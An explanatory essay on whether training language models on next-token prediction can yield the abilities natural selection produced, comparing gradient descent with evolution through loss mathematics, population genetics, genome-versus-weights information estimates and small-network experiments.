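# Can training on prediction produce the abilities that natural selection produced?

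## The two optimisation processes and the question

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It shaped the human brain, and with it the ability to make tools, plan hunts, raise crops and, much later, build computers. A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its training begins with predicting what comes next in a piece of writing, repeated over a large share of the text on the internet. The resulting programs can write software and explain chemistry, but researchers disagree about how far such abilities extend and whether training on prediction can give a machine the kind of competence that selection gave humans.

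### Outer optimisation and the inner algorithm

Natural selection and training on prediction each shape a system from outside, and that system then runs a procedure of its own. Outer optimisation is the shaping process, which keeps changes that score better, and the inner algorithm is the system's own procedure. The terms follow Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with competence as broad as a person's). In his first example, a program learns to play Pac-Man. The inner algorithm takes in screen pixels and outputs moves, while outer optimisation edits that algorithm so that its play tends to improve.

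In biology, natural selection is the outer process. It changes the genome, and thereby the brain, in ways that tend to raise reproductive success. The inner algorithm is the brain's processing, from the senses to the muscles. A person can think through a hard question and answer it with the brain they have, without any further selection.

For a language model the outer process is gradient descent. The model's computation is determined by a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each weight, the training program works out which small change would have made the actual next piece of text more probable, and it moves all the weights a little in those directions. Scott Alexander describes an example of the resulting inner algorithm in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model, Claude, predicts where a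 line of text will break, which requires keeping track of how many characters the line already holds. They found that Claude represents the relevant quantities as positions on coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and that it rotates these curves to compare one quantity with another. Alexander admits that his grasp of the geometry is rough, but his larger point doesn't depend on it. He argues that gradient descent produced this procedure because it helped prediction, and that no engineer wrote it.

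An inner algorithm need not search for anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separate what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Their simplest case is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in, but the cap itself does no searching. They similarly describe most organisms, such as plants, as carrying out rules of thumb that selection has already fixed. Human brains also search among possible actions in pursuit of goals, so people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past. The paper's example is building computers. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. One weak point is that brains learn a great deal after birth, and writers dispute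 whether training a language model corresponds to evolution, to learning within a lifetime, or to neither.

### The prediction objective

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Log loss is the penalty for that prediction, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits, while 0.5 gives 1 bit and 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. The penalty is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1 and infinite if it gave a probability of 0, so a model does badly if it rules out tokens that sometimes occur.

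The prediction objective is to minimise the average of this penalty over all positions in the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it as an average negative log-likelihood that gradient descent lowers. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this objective.

The average loss can never reach zero on ordinary text, because the same opening can continue in more than one way. Suppose a sentence begins "He poured himself a cup of", and in all writing of this kind half the continuations are "tea", a quarter are "coffee" and a quarter are "water". A model that gave exactly those probabilities would have a loss of 1 bit half of the time and 2 bits the other half, an average of 1.5 bits. A model that gave "tea" 0.25, "coffee" 0.25 and "water" 0.5 would have a loss of 2 bits for tea,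 2 for coffee and 1 for water. Its average would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits, which is 0.25 bits higher because its probabilities are wrong.

The same split holds in general. Write p(x) for the true probability of each possible next token x and q(x) for the model's probability. Then

expected log loss = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The term −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy of the next token. The model's probabilities do not appear in it, so improving the model cannot lower it. The remaining term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or prediction gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Pretraining can lower the loss only by shrinking this gap.

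Nobody knows the true entropy of human writing, which is the lowest average loss a model could reach in predicting it, so researchers have to estimate it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) does this by fitting a constant to curves of loss against computation. The loss above that constant approximates how far a model is from perfect prediction. The method relies on assumptions about what would happen with infinite data and computation, so any statement of how close a model has come to perfect prediction relies on them too.

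The floor also depends on what the model can see. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how the entropy of the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their fitted curves imply that each doubling of the visible text removes about a fifth of the uncertainty that longer context could still remove in a collection of machine-written short stories, and about a sixth in Wikipedia articles. Majumdar (2026) makes a related point about whole tasks in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The statement of a formal problem determines whether a proof of it is correct, whereas a medical diagnosis may depend on a test result that the prompt leaves out. A model that sees only the prompt cannot reduce the uncertainty caused by the missing result, but supplying the result does.

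### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the best-known statement of the conditions for selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population vary in their traits, the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. Darwin's example was a wolf pack in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and have more surviving cubs, which inherit the long legs. Philosophers have found cases that meet Lewontin's conditions without selection occurring, and cases of selection that don't meet them. For this comparison, it is enough to define selection as heritable variation together with differential reproduction.

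Fitness is the expected number of offspring, or of copies of a heritable variant, left in the next generation. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard rule for how a variant's share of an asexual population changes:

new share = old share × the variant's fitness ÷ the population's mean fitness.

Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest. If the rest have fitness 1, the variant has fitness 1.1 and the mean is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.1 = 1.001. After one generation, the variant's share rises only to 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or about 1.099%. But the ratio of its share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation, and at that rate the variant passes half the population after 49 generations and 99% after 97.

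The rule gives only the expected outcome, and chance matters a great deal while a variant is rare. Smith and colleagues cite J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that a single new mutant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of escaping early extinction. With a 10% advantage, its chance is roughly one in five, so most such mutations disappear even though they are improvements. Counting by generations also leaves out differences in speed. If two types each leave two offspring per lifetime, the one that lives and breeds at twice the rate will outgrow the other.

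Natural selection optimises without an agent or an aim. The essay *An Alien God* compares the process to water running downhill, and its examples show how little foresight is involved. In one of them, the light-sensitive cells of the human retina sit behind the nerves that serve them, which leaves a blind spot. Turning the retina round would take several changes at once, and each alone would blind the animal, so the better design never begins to evolve.

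Selection does have a direction, towards higher fitness. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, bases this on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so the contribution of selection never lowers mean fitness. In the worked example, mean fitness rises from 1.001 to about 1.0011, an increase that matches the variance in fitness across the population, about 0.0001. Over many generations, organisms come to look as if someone had designed them to leave descendants. Where relatives interact, Gardner replaces an individual's own fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts the individual's effects on the reproduction of kin, in proportion to relatedness.

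The theorem does not imply that a population's mean fitness will rise, because the spread of a trait can change the conditions under which everybody lives. Gardner's example is selfishness. Suppose that selfish individuals always have 0.2 more fitness than unselfish ones, but that everyone's fitness falls by 0.5 as the selfish share goes from zero to one. The selfish type takes over because it always has the advantage, yet mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.7. According to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, recognised that selection can lower mean fitness in this way. In pretraining, the criterion does not change, because the training text stays the same whatever the model has learned. Engineers also chose that criterion, and *the selfish machine*, a discussion of Darwinian ideas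 applied to AI, treats the contrast between blind and guided selection as the most important difference between biological evolution and the evolution of AI systems.

### What happens after pretraining

The language models that people use today have been trained further after pretraining. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) describes next-token prediction as one stage of training, whose direct product is very unlike current systems, and lecture slides from UT Austin also distinguish pretraining from the later training that shapes behaviour. This later training usually includes fine-tuning, which is continued training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, which is training on the measured results of a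 system's own actions. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, something such as a person's rating or a software test scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The target is now a good result, so a token becomes more probable if it led to one, whether or not a human writer would have put it there.

### Practical ability and three separate questions

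Practical ability here means competence at getting things done over time in an environment that responds. It differs from the ability to describe how people do those things. Someone may write an excellent manual on repairing water pumps and still fail to repair one because the bolt has seized, the replacement part is the wrong size and the customer needs the water back by noon. The repairer has to notice these problems, change the plan and keep going. The environment need not be physical. A program that edits a codebase, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again also exercises practical ability if it succeeds.

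The question of whether training on prediction can produce the abilities that natural selection produced combines three questions, and answering one does not answer the other two.

Do the two objectives favour the same abilities in the limit of unlimited data, computation and model size? Mathematically, a model with no prediction gap must match the true probabilities in every context that occurs, including those where the next word depends on a calculation, a physical cause or a writer's motive. The objective doesn't constrain the model in contexts that never occur in the data. People disagree about how much ability perfect prediction would require. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that there is no clear ceiling, but distinguishes this from the claim that language models are smarter than humans. Natural selection doesn't obviously favour intelligence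 even in the limit, since it produced grass as well as human brains, and grass also leaves many descendants.

Real systems have finite memory and computation, so they must choose what to represent. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the reducible part of the loss into an error from finite data and an error from a finite model, and both are always present in practice. Cagnetta and colleagues show one way that finite data limits learning. Tokens far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and a learner cannot detect a correlation weaker than the sampling noise. The noise shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, so the distance over which a model can use earlier text grows slowly. Prediction and natural selection might lead systems with finite resources to represent different things, even if the two would agree given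 unlimited resources. For example, line breaks occur throughout a body of text and each one adds to the loss, so a language model benefits from using some of its capacity to count characters. Counting characters has never helped an animal leave more offspring. An animal that misjudged how far a tiger can leap might leave none, while the same mistake in a language model would add a few bits of loss in a small number of documents.

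The engineering question is whether systems that start from prediction can reach human practical ability by any route, including reinforcement learning, outside tools, external memory and new designs. They could do so even if prediction and selection favour quite different abilities, provided that the later stages supply what pretraining leaves out. If closing the gap takes more data or computation than anyone can assemble, they could fail even though the two objectives agree in the limit. A theorem about perfect predictors is therefore weak evidence about any system that a company can build. A trained agent that manages a long project is weak evidence about the prediction objective itself, because reinforcement learning may be mainly responsible for that ability. Evidence about that objective has to come largely from base models, or from experiments that hold the later training fixed and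 vary the pretraining.

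## Which biological process pretraining resembles

Researchers compare pretraining both with natural selection and with the learning an animal does during its life. Those who compare it with natural selection liken a pretrained model to a newborn and ask how well it can go on to learn, while those who compare it with lifetime learning liken the model to an adult and look at what it can already do.

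The comparison has three common versions, which differ in what corresponds to evolution, what the learner inherits and what counts as its lifetime.

| Version | Plays the part of evolution | What the learner inherits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | The pretrained weights | Reinforcement learning and other later training |
| Pretraining as a lifetime | Engineers' design work | The training code | Pretraining |
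| The prompt as a lifetime | Pretraining | The pretrained weights | Working through one prompt |

### Pretraining as evolution

Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, called pretraining "our crappy evolution" in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks a machine should learn from its own experience, as he believes animals do, without first imitating human writing. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. He concludes that evolution gave the zebra's brain most of this ability, and that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

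Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with a blank network, because training can reinforce a good action only after the system happens to take one. Karpathy described an example of this cold start problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never earns a reward and doesn't learn. Developers now build such agents on top of a pretrained language model, and Karpathy thinks the earlier agents lacked the representations that pretraining supplies. On this view, pretraining and natural selection both provide a starting point from which trial and error can work.

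AlphaZero is the usual counterexample. It learned to play Go without studying human games, and it beat AlphaGo, which had started with them. Karpathy answers that Go is a simple, closed environment. AlphaZero does show that a program can learn from scratch when it can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result, but few practical tasks meet those conditions.

The amount of training text also looks more like the experience of a lineage than of a person. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, estimates that a human line of descent has heard about 730 billion words since behaviour became recognisably modern, assuming 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion tokens, and developers now often use trillions. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine*,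 describe the training of language models as a greatly accelerated form of evolution. They connect this to the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from it alone and so must inherit part of it. In their account, language models come to handle grammar by convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar traits.

But no genome recorded those 730 billion words. They affected the next generation's genes only through small differences in who survived and had children, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model's weights directly in response to the text. Grimmer uses the figure to make a different point, that engineers have put an evolutionary amount of data into what is structurally a single lifetime. Patel objects that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, not really knowledge itself, while pretraining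 puts knowledge straight into the weights.

### Pretraining as a lifetime

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes objects to the comparison with evolution because engineers already do the job evolution did. He matches the human genome with the code that trains a system, a person's learning with the training run, and an adult's thinking with the trained system. His main argument is that automated search works well for an algorithm that takes little compute to run, since the search has to run it many times, and is too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A single run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and its principles are simple enough for people to state, such as the expectation that something seen once will probably appear again. Byrnes therefore expects engineers to write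 the learning algorithm themselves and let it learn the complicated knowledge of the world. He points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms in this way.

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by counting steps. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. When a person dies, what their brain learned is lost, except for what they passed on through culture. Pope estimates that even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Developers of language models put most of their computation into one large run, rather than training millions of models from random weights, deleting them all and slightly adjusting the starting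 point.

Pope argues against a forecast called the sharp left turn, which holds that an AI's abilities may jump suddenly once its inner algorithm improves faster than gradient descent can improve it, as human abilities did within a short stretch of evolutionary time. He attributes the human jump to culture, which began to preserve learning that had been lost when people died, and he argues that AI training has no comparable loss to recover. He admits that developers also start each new model from scratch, but says each one uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old computation would add little.

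He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, an AI method whose structure is closer to evolution's. An outer loop adjusts a network's starting weights so that a short inner loop of training works well. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computation than the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner computation and got about the same performance, which suggests that imitating evolution's two-level structure gains little.

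Alexander gives a reason to expect the learning itself to be similar. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he describes nested loops of optimisation. Evolution shaped the genome, the genome gave the brain its learning algorithms, and those algorithms shape the connections between neurons. For a language model, the AI company takes the place of evolution and next-token prediction takes the place of the brain's learning. He considers predictive coding the most powerful of the brain's algorithms: the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and changes its connections to predict better. In his example, a child learns addition partly because only addition lets the child correctly predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this example oversimplified, and he describes the two kinds of prediction as close but not exact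 analogues. His comparison depends on the theory of predictive coding, which many neuroscientists find promising but which remains unproven.

The quantity of data is a serious problem for this version. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, allows 100 million words. Patel puts the training data for Meta's Llama 3 models at 15 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times as much if each token counts as a word. At Grimmer's 20,000 words a day, a person would need about two million years to take that in. The most likely reason a child needs so much less is that selection had already prepared the child's brain, whereas a network begins pretraining with random weights.

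People also keep learning throughout their lives. Byrnes points out that a person working on a hard problem keeps revising what they know, and needs what they worked out in the first few minutes for the next few. Without this continual learning, he writes, an adult would be like an amnesiac. By contrast, a model such as GPT-3 answers every question with the same weights after pretraining ends.

### The prompt as a lifetime

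A model can get better at a task from examples or feedback in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains several words in an invented code with their translations, the model may be able to translate the next word. Patel suggests that in-context learning corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Gradient descent produced the ability, much as evolution produced the brain's ability to learn, and the model then uses it to adapt to each prompt. In reply to Patel's objection about knowledge, Karpathy said that pretraining does two separate things. The model picks up facts, and it also builds small internal procedures from patterns in the text, including those used for in-context learning.

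The prediction objective rewards these procedures because the loss counts every token of a document. A model that works out from the first page of a manual how the writer uses an unfamiliar term will predict the remaining pages better. Selection has the same mathematical form in Grimmer's simple model of childhood. Suppose a child faces a series of tasks, and each failure carries a chance of death. The probability of surviving childhood is the product of the probabilities of surviving each task. A child who improves with practice, with chances of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on three tasks, survives with probability of about 0.85. A child who learns nothing and stays at 0.9 survives with probability 0.73. The logarithm of this product is a sum over tasks, and selection on that sum favours fast learners. The probability that a model gives to a whole document is also a product, over its tokens, and the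 log loss adds up the logarithms of the factors. Both totals improve most if the learner improves early.

Some evidence comes from looking inside small networks. Karpathy recalled a study in which researchers trained a network on sequences of x and y values that lay on a line. The network learned to predict the y for a new x from the earlier pairs, which amounts to fitting a line without changing any weights. The researchers found signs of gradient descent in the network's computation, and they could set the weights by hand so that the network carried out gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues published work of this kind in 2023, showing that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can hold a learning algorithm in its weights. But those networks saw only regression problems in training, so a model trained on web pages may learn from its prompt in some other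 way. Karpathy thinks language models may run a small gradient descent internally, but says that nobody knows.

Byrnes concedes that GPT-3 is a kind of learning algorithm that an automated search discovered, since its early layers compute something from the prompt and its later layers apply it. This is an exception to his rule that people write learning algorithms, but he doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

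The comparison with a lifetime is weakest on memory. A person's learning goes on changing the brain for decades, but what a model learns from a prompt doesn't change its weights, so it is gone at the next prompt unless someone saves it. Developers partly work around this with memory files, notes that the system reads at the start of later sessions.

Knowledge in the weights can also get in the way of learning from the prompt. When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a program for building a small chatbot, he made his own version of a standard component that divides training among several processors. His AI coding tools misinterpreted his version and kept trying to put the standard one back. He suspects that models rely too heavily on what they have memorised, and he would like to keep only a "cognitive core" that can solve problems but has little stored knowledge. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With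 Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz reports the same problem but disagrees with this solution, because he thinks a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb.

### How much each process passes on

One way to check Patel's distinction between knowledge and an algorithm for finding it is to compare the genome's capacity with the number of connections in the brain. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes corresponds to one byte per base pair.) An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times the genome's capacity, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. So it can't contain a list of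 the brain's connections.

A model's weights are such a list. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion of them, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 175 times as much as the genome. Anyone who copies the model copies every weight. By this measure a pretrained model corresponds to a grown brain, which is a reason not to treat the weights as an inheritance. Byrnes's match between the genome and the training code also fits poorly in size. A program of 8,000 lines, like Karpathy's, is a few hundred kilobytes of text, over a thousand times smaller than the genome. The comparison is rough, because software libraries would add to the program's size and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Still, it is hard to find anything in AI development that matches the genome in both size and function.

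A small genome can still carry a good deal of inborn ability, because one rule can specify many connections. An instruction to link every cell in one layer to its nearest neighbours in the next could fix millions of synapses. Mowshowitz argues along these lines against Patel that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of particular kinds of knowledge, in remarkably few bits. Alexander says the genome couldn't specify the vocabulary of a child's native language or the face of the child's mother. It could in principle specify how to walk, but he thinks it is too small for that to be worth the space.

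The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019, and Shuvaev and colleagues simulated it in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network, which plays the part of the genome, to generate the weights of a much larger one. The small network takes labels for two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. This method could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the generated networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any learning. The compression also helped with learning new tasks on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

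Pretraining compresses too, but much less tightly. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.07 bits per token, so the model can't have stored most of its training text word for word. Patel points out that the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its prompt, 35 million times as much. He wonders whether this is why models seem most intelligent when they are working on something in the prompt. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory.

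The ratio of 35 million exaggerates the difference in information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes no more than 17 bits. The model computes all 320 kilobytes of the cache from the prompt's tokens and its own weights, so the cache adds no information to them. Seventeen bits is a little over 200 times 0.07 bits. Mowshowitz adds that most tokens tell a model little new, and that one weight for roughly every 200 tokens is in some ways quite a lot.

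### An experiment that selects for learning

If evolution mainly passes on a capacity to learn, selection should be able to improve that capacity without improving performance at birth. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested this with small networks. They point out that earlier simulations, including the one with a genetic bottleneck, passed on weights that the parent had learned, whereas animals mostly don't inherit what their parents learned. In their method, called evolutionary conditioning, each network in a generation trains on the task by gradient descent, and the best performers after training become parents. Each child receives its parent's weights from before that training, with random noise added, so learning affects which networks reproduce but not what their offspring inherit.

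One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent and a standard genetic algorithm each reached 1,000 on their own. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, the networks managed about 5 steps before any training, no better than untrained ones. The other task was to learn the attributes of eight plants and animals, such as that a canary can sing. Performance before training didn't improve over 4,000 generations here either, but the number of passes through the data needed to learn the task fell from 1,597 to 148. Ordinary networks learned to tell plants from animals before they could tell birds from fish, while networks from late generations learned to separate all the categories at about the same time.

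In Midler and Pan Vazquez's experiment, selection produced networks that were no better at birth but learned about ten times faster, which is close to what Patel says evolution did. The networks were tiny, though, and the researchers tested them on the same task they had used for selection, so the experiment doesn't show that selection produced better learners in general. The offspring also inherited every weight, with no genomic bottleneck, although they didn't inherit what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues modelled the bottleneck but let learning pass to the next generation, so neither experiment reproduces both features of biological inheritance.

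### Which comparison to use

Karpathy's comparison with evolution helps explain why reinforcement learning works so much better after pretraining. That explanation requires only that both processes supply a starting point, and the zebra and the failed web agent are good evidence that they do. The comparison explains little about how a model acquires its abilities, and the size of the genome is a reason not to extend it that far.

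Pretraining is better compared to a lifetime of learning than to evolution for forecasting how quickly AI systems will improve. Developers choose the learning algorithm and use most of the computation to run it, so a model's progress depends on its design, its data and the length of training, all of which developers can change from one model to the next. However, a language model trains on far more data than a child receives, which limits what one can infer about efficiency from the comparison.

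Whether prediction can produce the abilities that selection produced is mostly a question about learning, since people have to learn skills as recent as writing software. Patel's version addresses this question most directly and suggests a test. If pretraining has produced a general learner, a base model should be able to learn from its prompt a skill that its training text doesn't contain. Good performance on familiar material is weaker evidence, because a model with 140 gigabytes of weights can store far more facts and routines than a genome could.

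## How strong each search process is

Prediction is a training objective, and gradient descent is one way to search for a model that meets it. Either can be used without the other. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) describes training a small language model on the prediction objective by random mutation and selection, without computing a gradient. Reinforcement learning does the reverse, using gradients to train for good results instead of good predictions. A difference in ability between an evolved system and a trained one could therefore come from the objective or from the strength of the search.

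### Slopes and blind changes

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the log loss, in proportion to how steeply the loss changes with that weight. To find these slopes, the training program runs the model forwards on a batch of text to get the loss, then works backwards through the same arithmetic, layer by layer. This backward pass, called backpropagation, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

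Mutation happens without any measurement of slopes. A copying error changes part of a genome, and the only feedback is the number of offspring that carry the change. Measuring a trillion slopes this way, one at a time, would take a trillion trials, while backpropagation finds them all with about as much computation as three forward passes.

Changing all the weights at once doesn't help much. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits a random change to d weights into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If each weight changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the part along the gradient has an average size of about 0.8, while the whole change has a length of about √d. The alignment, or the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient, is about 0.8/√d. For a model with 10¹² weights, √d is a million,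 so the alignment is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Half of the time, the change also points in a direction that increases the loss.

If the loss surface is a straight slope and the search keeps a random change only when it lowers the loss, half of the trials fail. The average gain per trial is then 0.4/√d of the gain from a gradient step of the same length, where d is the number of weights. With 10¹² weights, matching one gradient step takes about 2.5 million trials. The 1.25 million changes that the search keeps also move the weights about 1,100 step lengths sideways, which raises the loss if the surface is curved.

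On average, though, the blind search goes in the right direction. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a program that makes small random changes to all of a network's weights and keeps a change whenever the loss doesn't rise. They proved that, in the limit of small changes, the weights move down the gradient with random noise added, and their simulations showed the same behaviour with changes of ordinary size. For a single network, then, mutation and selection amount to very noisy gradient descent, but the proof doesn't cover populations or any mixing of genes.

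### Selection climbs a gradient through the available variation

Animal breeders have a formula for how far a population moves in one generation:

R = h²S.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the change R in a trait's average after one generation of selection. S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population, and the heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation due to the additive effects of genes. If cattle average 500 kilograms, a breeder uses only animals that average 540, and the heritability is 0.4, the calves will grow to an average of 516 kilograms.

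The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended this to many traits at once in 1979:

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values, and β is the gradient of log mean fitness with respect to those averages, so β points in the direction that raises fitness fastest. The matrix G describes how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. Gradient descent has the same form, with a learning rate in place of G.

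The matrix can greatly slow the response to selection. Suppose longer legs and a lighter body would both help an animal, with β = (0.1, −0.1) for leg length and weight, and both traits have a heritable variance of 1. If the traits vary independently, the response is (0.1, −0.1). If the genes that lengthen legs usually add weight too, with a covariance of 0.9, leg length changes by 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 and weight by −0.01, a tenth of the change under the same selection pressure. If a population has no heritable variation in some direction, selection can't move it that way until mutation supplies some.

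Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, uses this result to argue that gradient descent and evolution are the same kind of process, and that backpropagation is just a vastly more efficient way to compute the update. But Lande's equation multiplies the gradient by G, which can turn the response to selection well away from the steepest direction. The equation also assumes that traits follow a bell curve, and β can't be read as a gradient if an animal's fitness depends on what the others are like. Within those limits, Buckman is right that both processes follow the gradient, and the large differences between them are in speed and noise.

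### How much selection can learn in a generation

Selection gathers information about an environment only by letting some variants leave more offspring than others, and the population has to survive the process. If half of the offspring die in each generation, one of every two survives, which provides at most one bit per generation. In 1961, Motoo Kimura estimated from the number of deaths a species can sustain that selection had put roughly 10⁸ bits into the genomes of higher organisms in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. At one generation a year, that is 0.2 bits per generation.

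Sexual reproduction raises the limit on how much a population can gain per generation. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), David MacKay modeled a genome with G positions, where fitness is the number of positions that hold the better of two variants. His population gains at most about one bit per generation without recombination, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it. If each position is equally likely to be good or bad, the number of good positions varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the fitter half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, and recombination then restores most of the variation by shuffling the survivors' genes. For G = 10⁸, the average rises by about 4,000 good positions in the first generation. Real genes are linked on chromosomes and their effects interact, so real populations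 should fall well short of this.

About 250,000 generations separate people from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. At Kimura's rate, selection would have added 50,000 bits in that time, or about six kilobytes. Either selection worked much faster than Kimura thought, as MacKay's model allows, or the step from an ape's practical ability to a person's took rather few genetic changes and the rest came from learning. By contrast, one training run sets all the weights of a model such as Llama 3 70B. Those weights can hold about 10¹² bits, but nobody knows how much of that capacity holds something useful.

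Population size sets another limit. Chance alone makes the share of a variant rise and fall from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. For a new variant with advantage s in a population of N breeding individuals with two copies of each gene, Kimura's formula gives the probability that it eventually takes over:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A new genetic variant with no effect has a probability of 1/(2N) of spreading through the whole population, where N is the effective population size. Geneticists put the long-run effective size of the human population at around 10,000, which makes this probability 0.005%. An advantage of 0.1% raises it to 0.2%, or 40 times as much, but an advantage of 0.001% raises it only to about 0.006%. Selection has little effect on advantages smaller than about 1/(2N), a limit biologists call the drift barrier. Harmful variants with disadvantages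 below this limit spread almost as easily as neutral ones.

Gradient descent is also noisy, because each batch is only a sample of the text. But a weight stays adjustable, so a small, consistent gradient adds up over many steps. In a population, drift eventually removes one of two competing variants, after which selection can't act on the difference. A language model can therefore acquire habits that each reduce its prediction loss by a tiny fraction of a bit, whereas a small population of animals can't evolve a trait that raises fitness by only one part in 100,000.

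### Which behaviours selection can find

In 2007 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of what can evolve in a reasonable time. In this model, a behaviour is a rule that responds to every situation with either +1 or −1. A situation is a list of n yes-or-no facts, and an ideal rule f gives the best response to each situation. The fitness of an organism with rule r is the average of r(x)f(x) over the situations x that it meets. Fitness is 1 for an organism that always responds correctly and 0 for one that responds correctly half the time.

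In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutant rules, and the fitness of each is estimated from a limited number of situations. If any mutants beat the parent by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant about as good as the parent replaces it. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process reaches a fitness of at least 1 − ε for every rule in the class, from any starting point. The numbers of generations, mutants and situations must also grow at most polynomially in n and 1/ε.

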